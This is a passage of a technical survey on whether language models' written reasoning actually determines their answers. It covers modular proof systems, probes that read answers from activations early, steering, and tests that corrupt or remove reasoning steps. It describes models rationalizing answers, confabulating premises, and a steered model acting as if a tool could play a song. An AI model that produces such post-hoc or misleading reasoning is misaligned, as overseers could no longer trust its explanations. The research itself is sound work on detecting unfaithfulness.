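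On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model used in this way answered 58.75% of questions correctly. The same model scored 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The direct score was so low mostly because the scoring method required an exact match with the right answer. When the model only had to choose among listed options, it scored 57.31% without writing any steps. The results suggest that the restrictions did not harm accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of a large improvement in reasoning.

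The original system had no way to determine when to stop. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes a second version, which uses separate fine-tuned models for selection and inference and adds two more models. One of these, the "halter", takes the question and the latest conclusion and predicts whether the question can now be answered. If so, the halter is given the conclusion and the answer options, but not the question, and picks the option closest to the conclusion. If no conclusion is sufficient within the allowed number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".

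The other addition is a value function, a model that estimates whether the latest step is correct. The system generates several possible next steps for each partial trace (the sequence of selections and conclusions so far), keeps the highest-scoring traces, and repeats. This search raised accuracy on depth-5 ProofWriter questions from 38.4% to 63.4%.

Creswell and Shanahan call a trace connected if every selected sentence comes from the context or from an earlier conclusion, and valid if every conclusion also follows from the sentences selected for it. The selection model outputs only sentence numbers, so a trace is almost certain to be connected, but whether it is valid still depends on the inference model. "Faithful" in their title means that the computation mirrors this definition of validity, which is a stronger requirement than accurately reporting how the system reached its answer.

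### Checks on whether the answer depends on the context

Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on reasoning over the context. For questions based on EntailmentBank, they replaced the context with one from another problem. For ProofWriter questions, they removed the facts and left only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. They compared their system, without search, with two models that write a whole proof and then an answer:

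| System | EntailmentBank, right context | EntailmentBank, random context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, inference and halter | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof followed by answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter with an added answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Removing the ProofWriter facts lowered the score of the model that writes a proof and then an answer by only about four points, so its proofs can't have contributed much to that score. EntailmentWriter's result on those questions is less informative because its score was close to chance (50%) even with the facts. The tests changed the context but not the written steps, so they directly show only that the answers depend on the context. The modular system's answer also depends on its trace, but we know this from the system's design.

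With the ProofWriter facts missing, the modular system answered "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases and gave an answer in the other 30.3%. Its overall accuracy was 29.5%. If both figures cover the same questions, about 97% of the answers it gave were right even though the context did not support them, which weakens the result for the modular system. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the rival model found rules whose conclusion matched the question. Their own selection model also takes the question as input and might have done the same, after which the inference model would have output the rule's conclusion. The trace would show a rule with no fact to satisfy it, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

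With search, the modular system answered 83.2% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly when the context held only relevant sentences and 72.9% when it also held distractors. A model that wrote the proof in one pass, combined with the same halter and a similar search, scored 82.9% without distractors and 76.2% with them. But the one-pass model made up facts in 40% of the problems with distractors, while the modular system made up none.

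### Choosing between answers by their proofs

The systems described so far need someone to supply the facts. Entailer gets them from the language model itself and works backwards from each possible answer. Tafjord and colleagues say that a model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, and they use the probability of that answer as a score for direct belief. They trained a single model to propose premises for a statement, score its belief in a statement, and score whether premises entail a conclusion.

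For each answer option, rewritten as a hypothesis, Entailer samples up to six sets of premises. It discards a set if the model gives any premise, or the inference itself, a score below 0.5. It then scores the remaining proofs:

proof score = product of the premise scores × entailment score

Suppose the model gives "a suit of armor conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.6. If it gives 0.95 each to the premises that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, and 0.98 to the inference, the proof scores about 0.88. Entailer then tries to prove the premises in the same way, to a maximum depth of three. It keeps a proof of a premise only if that proof scores higher than the premise's direct score. For the hypothesis itself, it always uses the score of a proof, and it returns the answer whose proof scores highest.

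Choosing answers by proof did not reduce accuracy. Entailer answered 75.2% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 75.4% on QuaRTz, a set about qualitative relationships, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% when it relied on direct belief alone. The search was slow, though, taking about six minutes per question for proofs up to depth three.

In the comparison with Macaw described earlier, annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. These were one-step proofs of right answers, so the ratings are weak evidence about longer proofs or about how convincing Entailer is when it is wrong.

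### Revising beliefs with a constraint solver

Entailer scores each answer separately and can accept statements that contradict each other. REFLEX, a system by Kassner and colleagues, considers all the answers together and uses a solver to remove contradictions. REFLEX first uses Entailer's model to generate premises for each answer, then premises for those premises, and does the same for the negation of each statement. The resulting graph averages more than 350 statements per question. The model labels each statement true or false and assigns a confidence to the label.

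Rules link the statements. Under some rules, certain premises imply a conclusion. Under others, a statement and its negation can't both be true, or one answer option should be true. The solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Reversing a label adds the model's confidence in that label to the total, and breaking a rule adds the rule's weight.

In one example, the model rated as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders. Suppose the confidences were 0.8 for giraffes and 0.9 for spiders. Rejecting the giraffe statement would carry a penalty of 0.8, but it would also conflict with the premises that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. If resolving that conflict added 0.7, the total penalty would be 1.5, compared with 0.9 for rejecting the spider statement. The solver would therefore reject the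 spider statement, as it did in the example, despite the model's higher confidence in it.

Kassner and colleagues define consistency as the share of rules with accepted premises whose conclusion the system also accepts. On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 85.7–88.2% to about 96%. An increase is expected because the solver is designed to remove such conflicts. Answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on EntailmentBank, from 74.0% to 75.0% on OpenBookQA and from 80.2% to 80.0% on QuaRTz. Kassner and colleagues did not conduct a user study.

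### What the guarantee covers

In each of these systems, the guarantee covers the path from the displayed steps to the output. It doesn't explain how a neural component chose a rule, proposed a premise or assigned a score of 0.95. Kassner and colleagues' disclaimer about the language model inside REFLEX applies to the other systems too. The systems also differ in how far the question, or a candidate answer, can influence the tree:

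| System | Where the question or answer has an influence | Where it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative ProofWriter | The final lookup | Deriving conclusions |
| FaiRR | Choosing rules and facts, judging when to stop | Writing each conclusion |
| Selection-Inference | Choosing sentences | Writing each conclusion |
| Creswell and Shanahan's system | Choosing sentences, scoring steps, judging when to stop | Writing each conclusion |
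| Entailer | Proposing and scoring premises | The formula that combines the scores |
| REFLEX | Proposing premises, deciding which labels to reverse | The solver's rule of lowest cost |

Even the influence in the middle column would be easier to assess if each component performed the function it is named for. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the components of neural module networks do so. These systems build a separate network for each question out of smaller modules, arranged to mirror the question's steps. To count the dogs in a picture, for example, one module might find the dogs and pass its result to another that counts. A user who saw this layout would assume that the "find" module had found the dogs.

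Subramanian and colleagues examined the modules' intermediate outputs on two datasets that require several reasoning steps. The outputs differed from what the modules were supposed to produce, so the layout was not a faithful explanation even though the answer passed through every module. Extra supervision during training and different module designs made the networks much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

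Systems that pass sentences between components are less prone to this problem, because a user can read "lions are often white" and check whether it follows from the selected facts. Creswell and Shanahan also trained each component separately and never trained the whole pipeline to produce right answers, so training did not directly reward a selection model for choosing sentences that would signal the answer to the next component. Still, a label such as "selection" only describes what a component was trained to do. The result with the missing ProofWriter facts suggests that a selector may match rules to the question without checking that their conditions hold.

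### Rationalization through search

Rationalization can still occur in the choice of steps. Suppose the context in the lion example also mentioned a green lion. Creswell and colleagues use this case to show that a user could see which lion the system had relied on. But the selection model might have picked the white lion because the language model already associated lions with pale colours, or because "white" seemed a likely answer. The tree would still have produced the answer, since selecting the green lion would have led to "green". But it would also be a rationalization in an important sense, because the system would have selected evidence to fit a conclusion it was already biased towards.

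Intervening on the tree would not expose this. If a user replaced the fact about the white lion with one about the green lion, the answer would change whether or not the system had a preference when it chose its evidence. A better test would be to reword the question to hint at a colour and see whether the system chose different evidence.

Hiding the question from the selector would close this route, but it would also make the search much slower and less successful. The iterative ProofWriter has to derive every possible conclusion, while FaiRR, whose selectors are given the statement, generated almost no irrelevant conclusions and ran 3.5 times as fast. Bostrom and colleagues' search also reached far fewer true goals when the component that chose its steps was not given the goal.

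The harm that a preference for one answer can do depends on the facts and on the steps that the system accepts. In the original Charlie theory, no choice of sentences can yield "Dave is quiet" as long as every inference is correct, so a system that favoured this statement could not prove it. Science questions are less safe because a model judges the steps and can make mistakes. If it accepts a bad proof of a false hypothesis 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of six such proofs is about 26%. Tafjord and colleagues found that Entailer's generator will produce some kind of proof for any false hypothesis. They had people label about 3,700 proofs of wrong answers and used them to train the model to recognize false premises and bad inferences.

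Entailer also gives every answer option the same number of attempts, so a favoured answer doesn't win just because the system searched longer for support. A system that stops at the first acceptable proof lacks this protection. Creswell and Shanahan's halter stops each trace as soon as a conclusion seems to answer the question, so the order in which the system explores the evidence can affect the result. Their value function also takes the question as input and could in principle favour traces that lead to an expected answer. Some evidence suggests that it mostly scores the quality of the steps, since a version trained on EntailmentBank raised ProofWriter accuracy to 88.0%, compared with 88.1% for one trained on ProofWriter itself.

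Equal search doesn't prevent Entailer's direct belief in an answer from influencing the proof's score. In the sample of Entailer's failures described earlier, 20% involved a premise that nearly repeated the hypothesis. The score of such a proof largely reflects the model's belief in the restated answer. The system still chooses the answer by its proof, as designed, but such a proof adds little to the model's initial belief.

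In REFLEX, confidence in an answer can change the evidence, because the solver can resolve a conflict by reversing either a premise or a conclusion. In one question about which object would float, the model rejected the claim that a glass marble would float but accepted premises that implied it. The solver kept the judgment about the marble and reversed the weakest premise. The revision was correct here, but the same procedure would keep a confident wrong answer. In other cases the solver breaks a rule instead, and REFLEX removes that rule from the final graph. A user who saw only that graph would not learn that the model had initially accepted an argument against the answer.

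## Whether the answer is fixed before the tree is written

A model can write a tree's leaves first and still fit the tree to an answer that was present internally from the start. To check for this, researchers examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each token and layer. They test whether the activations predict the answer before the reasoning begins, whether this internal signal helps to cause the answer, and whether later reasoning can still change it. An answer that is predictable early is settled only if the reasoning that follows would not change it; otherwise it is an early guess.

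### Training a probe

Cox and colleagues gave five small models yes-or-no questions, with a prompt that ended in "Let's think step by step:". They recorded the activations x at the final colon, the last token before the reasoning, then let the model reason and answer. From 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

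w = mean(x | yes) − mean(x | no)

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on it point in the direction w. AUROC, used earlier for true and false goals, is now the probability that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no", so guessing again gives 0.5. On the Charlie question, such a probe would use the activations just before the first leaf to predict whether the model will end with "True".

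| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a statement follow from the premises? (Logical Deduction) | 0.688–0.878 |

An earlier pilot on one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, found similar results with only 100 training and 150 held-out questions per dataset. AUROC was above 0.9 at some layer on every dataset except Logical Deduction. Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores inflates a probe's AUROC slightly, but not enough to explain values near 1.

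Logical Deduction is the task closest to an entailment tree. A typical question gives the relative positions of three books and asks whether the black one is leftmost. Written reasoning helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers largely while writing.

### Controls

A probe can reach a high AUROC even if the model hasn't chosen an answer, because the activations encode the question's wording, and the wording may reveal the answer, as when a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. A classifier given only the text controls for this. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, a text-only classifier scored 0.631. Probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, which is not statistically better than the text-only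 classifier, and 0.976 at the end. Without that baseline, 0.68 might have been mistaken for evidence of an early decision.

A probe may also track the correct answer instead of the model's own, so researchers need to test it on questions the model gets wrong. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) did this with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On 102 questions that the model answered incorrectly, their probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%.

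Testing a probe on held-out questions shows whether it has merely memorized the training questions. When Han and colleagues made their probe larger, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9% on the training questions but stayed at chance on held-out ones. A probe can also fail because it is too weak to detect a signal that is present. To test for this, they added a faint copy of the correct answer's representation to the activations, and the probe detected it. The probe can therefore find that kind of signal, but the model might encode its answer differently.

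Their main concern, which matters especially for proofs, was that a probe in the middle of a proof may pick up the next name to be written and not the final answer. This could happen because a model's activations just before it writes a word must contain what is needed to produce that word. They tested this on DecisionDepth, a synthetic task that includes chains of rules leading to one of several candidates. At the token before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases. A second probe, trained on the same activations to find the final answer, was correct in 22.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

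The result reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice knowledge questions. Probes found the final answer much more easily than the option the reasoning would mention next, even before the reasoning had named any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell what caused the reversal.

### How early the answer is predictable

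Probes can also predict reasoning models' final answers early on some tasks. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671B) and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. Their probes pooled the activations of all the tokens so far, because probes on a single token performed near chance. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before another model could from the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. On harder science questions, the probe started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

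Before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B generated their first reasoning token, Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict whether the models would call a tool, with AUROCs above 0.9. However, that decision depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable tool, and determining this takes less inference than a proof.

When an answer requires many dependent steps, probes tend to detect it only late in the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B go through a list of digits and say whether a given digit occurred an even or odd number of times. Their probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.94 after the last. On easier tasks the probe found an early signal of the answer, but in almost all of them this signal was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when told not to reason. They therefore describe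 the signal as a coarse "gist" and not the result of a hidden chain of steps.

The evidence from rule-reasoning tasks is mixed. On DecisionDepth, the probe's accuracy was at chance before the reasoning (17.8%) and halfway through it (18.1%), then reached 85.7% one token before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, got 98.7% of these problems right, so the low early scores don't reflect an inability to do the task.

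In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two tasks that resemble RuleTaker: ProsQA, which tests planning, and PrOntoQA, which *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced. In PrOntoQA, a program states a fact such as "Fae is a cat", builds a proof by moving up a hierarchy of categories, and adds distractor sentences to block shortcuts. After each reasoning step, Li and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations and checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then measured how often the result of this check matched whether the answer had appeared in the text.

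Agreement ranged from 49.5% to 91.4% of steps on PrOntoQA, but only from 4.4% to 36.5% on ProsQA. A mismatch alone doesn't show which came first. But across the experiments, lower agreement tended to go with answers that appeared internally well before they appeared in the text. In one ProsQA example, a 32-billion-parameter model had the answer internally by the first step, though with a probability just above 0.3, which is better described as a guess than a settled answer.

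### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A signal can predict an answer without helping to produce it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step predicted with an AUROC of 0.787 whether the reasoning would succeed, but the paper's subtitle describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal". Researchers test for causation by changing the activations, which is called steering, and checking whether the answer changes.

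Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of the probe direction to its activations:

x′ = x + αw

They applied this at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, as expected if a damaged model had started guessing between two options. Pushing along the probe direction changed more answers, and the difference was largest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models.

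The written reasoning often changed too. One model normally reasoned correctly about a sentence on Lionel Messi, but under steering it wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows from that. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, and in an entailment tree it would appear as a false leaf. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises stayed true but the answer no longer followed from them. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and papayas cost more, then judged "Limes is the cheapest" implausible, which would be an invalid last step in a tree.

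Another model classified 200 of the steered responses. It labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, while 108 had both faults and five had neither. In the pilot, which used weaker steering on sports questions, 31 of 69 responses showed confabulation and 34 showed non-entailment. Damage from stronger steering probably explains the larger share with both faults in the later study, since that share rose with steering strength.

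These results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the model's original early guess did. The push continued through the tokens of the answer, so it may have just made one answer word more likely, which would explain the non-entailment cases. Confabulation is harder to explain this way because the premises changed too. But the push may also have altered how the network represented Messi, in which case the false premise would accurately reflect a corrupted fact.

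The causal evidence for reasoning models is mixed. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe scored above 0.9 on the anachronism questions, but steering had a negligible effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering decisions about tool calls. Their strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way they steered. Steering with a true-versus-false direction taken from PrOntoQA, with similar activation sizes, reversed none.

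Their example shows what a rationalized decision can look like. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it noted the same mismatch but then set the volume to 100, as if the tool could play the song. Here too, the steering continued while the model reasoned, so the model could not reconsider without it.

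Han and colleagues found that a candidate answer represented in a model's activations can also control the text without controlling the final answer. They replaced the activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The next name changed to match in 70.0% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and it doesn't rule out a small effect on the answer.

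### Early guesses that the reasoning overturns

In one response, DeepSeek-R1 worked through what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. Boppana and colleagues would have counted this as an early commitment if they had stopped measuring at step 37.

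DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations, sudden realizations and reversals about half as often in responses where the probe stayed highly confident throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the others). This suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither the probe nor the text consistently changed first, so they could not establish that the written reconsideration caused the revision.

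Confident guesses can also be temporary on harder problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models mathematics, science and logic puzzles and asked for an answer after each sentence of reasoning. In some responses, the model made one or more confident guesses that differed from its final answer, then settled on that answer, often within a single sentence. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so their results can't show how often an answer is settled before the first step.

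Cox and colleagues' results on anachronism questions are the clearest evidence that an answer can be predictable without being settled. Their probes predicted these answers almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer, all five models changed their answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models hold the early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

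### Checking or rationalizing

A language model could guess an answer early and then check it by reasoning, just as a student who sees the answer to an easy problem at once may still work through it and would change the answer if the working disagreed. A high AUROC is therefore not proof of rationalization. The confabulation results are harder to explain this way, because a model that checked its answer against the facts should not have said that Messi plays a different sport. But steering that lasts throughout the response may corrupt the check as well as the guess.

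Questions where the early guess is right can't settle the matter. If a probe shows "True" before a model proves that Charlie is quiet, checking and rationalizing would both produce the full proof. The informative cases are those where the guess is wrong. If the reasoning checks the guess, the model should abandon wrong guesses more often than right ones:

P(answer changes | guess wrong) > P(answer changes | guess right)

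The comparison has to be between guesses of similar confidence, because wrong guesses may simply be weaker and easier to dislodge.

A steering experiment could test this directly if the steering stopped before the reasoning began. A researcher would steer the model towards "False" on the Charlie question, confirm with a separately trained probe that the guess had changed, and then let the model write the tree without further steering. If it derived that Charlie is kind, young and quiet and answered "True", the reasoning would have corrected the guess. If it dropped or altered a step so that the tree supported "False", it would have rationalized. If it wrote a correct proof but still answered "False", the answer would not have depended on the tree. None of the steering experiments described here stopped steering before the reasoning began.

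*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes that predict, before the reasoning begins, whether a model will rationalize an answer suggested by a hint. Training such a probe requires examples already labelled as rationalization, so some other test must identify them first.

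## Tests that corrupt, remove or replace steps

A probe can predict an answer, but it can't show whether the written steps affect that answer. An intervention test checks this by changing the steps while the question stays the same. For a tree, the procedure is:

1. The model reads the question and writes a tree and an answer.
2. The tester edits the tree, for instance by changing "Charlie is young" to "Charlie is not young".
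3. The tester puts the edited tree in the model's context as if the model had written it.
4. The model answers the question with the edited tree held fixed.
5. The tester compares this answer with the original one.

Sampling alone can change an answer, so the tester has to use greedy decoding or repeat the procedure many times.

The tester must also decide what to do with the steps that follow the edit. The tester must remove the root, because the model could otherwise copy it, as Gontier and colleagues' models could when given proofs. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) showed or hid the final answer in a prompt and found that models relied far more on a visible answer than on the reasoning supplied with it. After removing the root, the tester can either ask for an answer immediately or let the model write the remaining steps. *Project Ariadne* (2026) takes the second approach,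 replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the model from that point. This lets the edit affect later steps, but it also gives the model a chance to correct the contradiction.

### Edits that a tree allows

A tree records which sentences support which, so a tester can target a particular dependency. The Charlie tree allows at least seven kinds of edit:

- Deleting a leaf, such as "Charlie is big" in step 3.
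- Negating an intermediate conclusion, so that step 2 ends in "Charlie is not young".
- Cutting a subtree, which removes "Charlie is young" and everything that supports it.
- Rewiring a step, so that step 3 cites "Charlie is kind" in place of "Charlie is young".
- Truncating the tree, for example after step 1.
- Paraphrasing a node, so that "Charlie is kind" becomes "Charlie is a kind person".
- Replacing the whole tree with one for another statement, or with meaningless filler.

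Paraphrasing should not change the answer, so it serves as a control. The other edits remove or contradict the tree's support for "Charlie is quiet". But the theory is still part of the question, so a model can recover a missing leaf from it.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Let A(Q, T) be the model's answer to question Q with tree T in its context. T\* is the edited tree, V(T\*) is the answer that the edited tree implies, and ∅ means no tree. If s is the conclusion that the tester altered and R is the set of steps that the model writes after the edit, four useful measures are:

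Change rate = P[A(Q, T\*) ≠ A(Q, T)]

Following rate = P[A(Q, T\*) = V(T\*)]

Repair rate = P[s ∈ R]

No-tree agreement = P[A(Q, T) = A(Q, ∅)]

When there are more than two possible answers, the following rate is stricter than the change rate, because an edit might make the model give a third answer, which would count as a change even though the model did not follow the tree. The repair rate is how often the model restores the original conclusion, in the same or equivalent words.

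These measures miss changes in confidence that don't alter the answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded score for free-form reasoning, the drop in the log-probability of the original answer a after an edit turns the reasoning r into r\*:

score = log p(a | Q, r) − log p(a | Q, r\*)

A score of 2 means that the original answer has become about seven times less likely.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Some researchers test only questions that the model originally answered correctly, and Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can bias the following rate. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and follows the edit on 90% of those and on 50% of the rest. Its following rate is 82% overall but 90% among the correct answers. In general, with F = 1 when the model follows the edit and R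 = 1 when its original answer was right, the gap is:

gap = Cov(F, R) / P(R = 1)

Pan and Pan measured the effect of counting only correct answers, using arithmetic problems built as graphs of operations, where a program can compute the right answer after any edit. This restriction raised the scores of all four systems tested, including a 7.4 percentage point increase for GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's increase.

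### Four edits to the Charlie tree

The results below are invented. They show how often two imaginary models answer "False" to "Charlie is quiet" under the closed-world assumption when given the tree without its root.

| Edit | Answer the tree implies | Model A says "False" (invented) | Model B says "False" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 2% | 2% |
| Negate "Charlie is young" | False | 88% | 9% |
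| Delete "Charlie is big" | False | 35% | 6% |
| Step 3 cites "Charlie is kind", not "Charlie is young" | False | 14% | 5% |
| Reword "Charlie is kind" | True | 3% | 3% |
| No tree at all | – | 40% | 4% |

Model A depends heavily on the tree's statement about Charlie's age. Deleting "Charlie is big" has less effect, perhaps because the model finds that fact in the theory. Rewiring step 3 has little effect, since "Charlie is young" still appears in step 2 and the model may ignore which sentences a step cites. Model A's average following rate over the three damaging edits, 46%, does not show these differences.

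Model B's following rate is 7%, and it gives almost the same answers with or without a tree, so its tree has little influence on its answer to this question.

### Mediation analysis

An intervention test changes the tree and keeps the question fixed. Mediation analysis also changes the question, and splits the effect of that change into a part that passes through the tree and a part that does not. The method comes from causal statistics, and *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates it with scurvy. Food affects a sailor's risk of scurvy partly by supplying vitamin C, which is the mediator. If his vitamin C intake stays constant while his food changes, any change in his risk is a direct effect of the food. In a test of entailment trees, the tree is the mediator.

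Suppose that Q is the original Charlie question and Q′ is the same question with "Charlie is blue" changed to "Charlie is white". T(Q) is the proof the model writes for Q, and T(Q′) is its output for Q′, which reports that it found no proof. Y is the probability that the model answers "True". In the standard definitions, which *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) sets out in general form, the two effects are:

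direct effect = E[Y(Q′, T(Q))] − E[Y(Q, T(Q))]

indirect effect = E[Y(Q′, T(Q′))] − E[Y(Q′, T(Q))]

They add up to the total effect of changing the question. With invented numbers, the model might answer "True" with these probabilities:

| | Original tree T(Q) | New output T(Q′) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question Q | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Changed question Q′ | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Changing the question lowers the probability of "True" by 0.85 in total. The direct effect accounts for 0.35 of this drop (from 0.95 to 0.60) and the indirect effect for 0.50 (from 0.60 to 0.10). If the tree were post hoc, the indirect effect would be near zero, because the answer would change with the question regardless of the tree.

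The split depends on the order of the changes. If the tester first swaps the tree and keeps the original question, the effect through the tree is 0.65 (from 0.95 to 0.30). *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies mediation analysis to free-form reasoning and interprets a high indirect effect as a sign that the model gives more weight to the reasoning steps than to the problem. Anyone making such a claim needs to specify which comparison produced the number.

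### Lanham and colleagues' four tests

Most evidence from intervention tests comes from linear chains of thought, not from entailment trees. Many later studies adapt tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback to act as an assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and then asked the model for the most likely answer.

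In the truncation test, they cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time. They plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the full chain, and calculated the area over the curve (AOC). An AOC of zero means the model gave the same answer wherever they cut the chain, and a higher value means the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

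In the second test, another language model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options included the correct 7.2% but not 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
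|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

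Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Those sets are the closest to EntailmentBank's grade-school questions, so this model's explanations affected its answers least on the kind of question researchers built entailment trees for.

How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the AOC was the second highest. Reasoning evidently changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better.

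Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to check whether reasoning could affect the answer through something other than its meaning. The extra tokens might give theネットwork more computation before it answers, so they replaced each chain with dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy did not improve. The wording might also carry hidden information, so they had a language model that had not seen the question paraphrase the beginning of each chain, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task. Neither test rules out hidden computation in other models, but in this one the benefit of reasoning seems to have come from its content.

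Later researchers also use filler to test whether reasoning affects the answer at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues then compared how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. The researchers also varied difficulty, using sums of two to sixteen numbers. Larger models changed their answers less often on each kind of sum, and models of a given size changed them less often on easier sums, since a model has less need of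 written reasoning when it can already do the task without it.

Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and they present each test as ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

### Breaking a question into subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest large test of a tree-like format. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model splits the question into subquestions about when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and concludes that The Shins came first. In tree form, the two dates are the leaves and the conclusion is the root. In harder questions, a subquestion can use the answer to an earlier one, which adds intermediate nodes. Unlike EntailmentBank, the method takes its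 facts from the model's memory.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares ordinary chain of thought with two ways of breaking a question into subquestions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and their answers in one pass. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that does not contain the original question. It then receives the original question with all the answers and gives a final answer.

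| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
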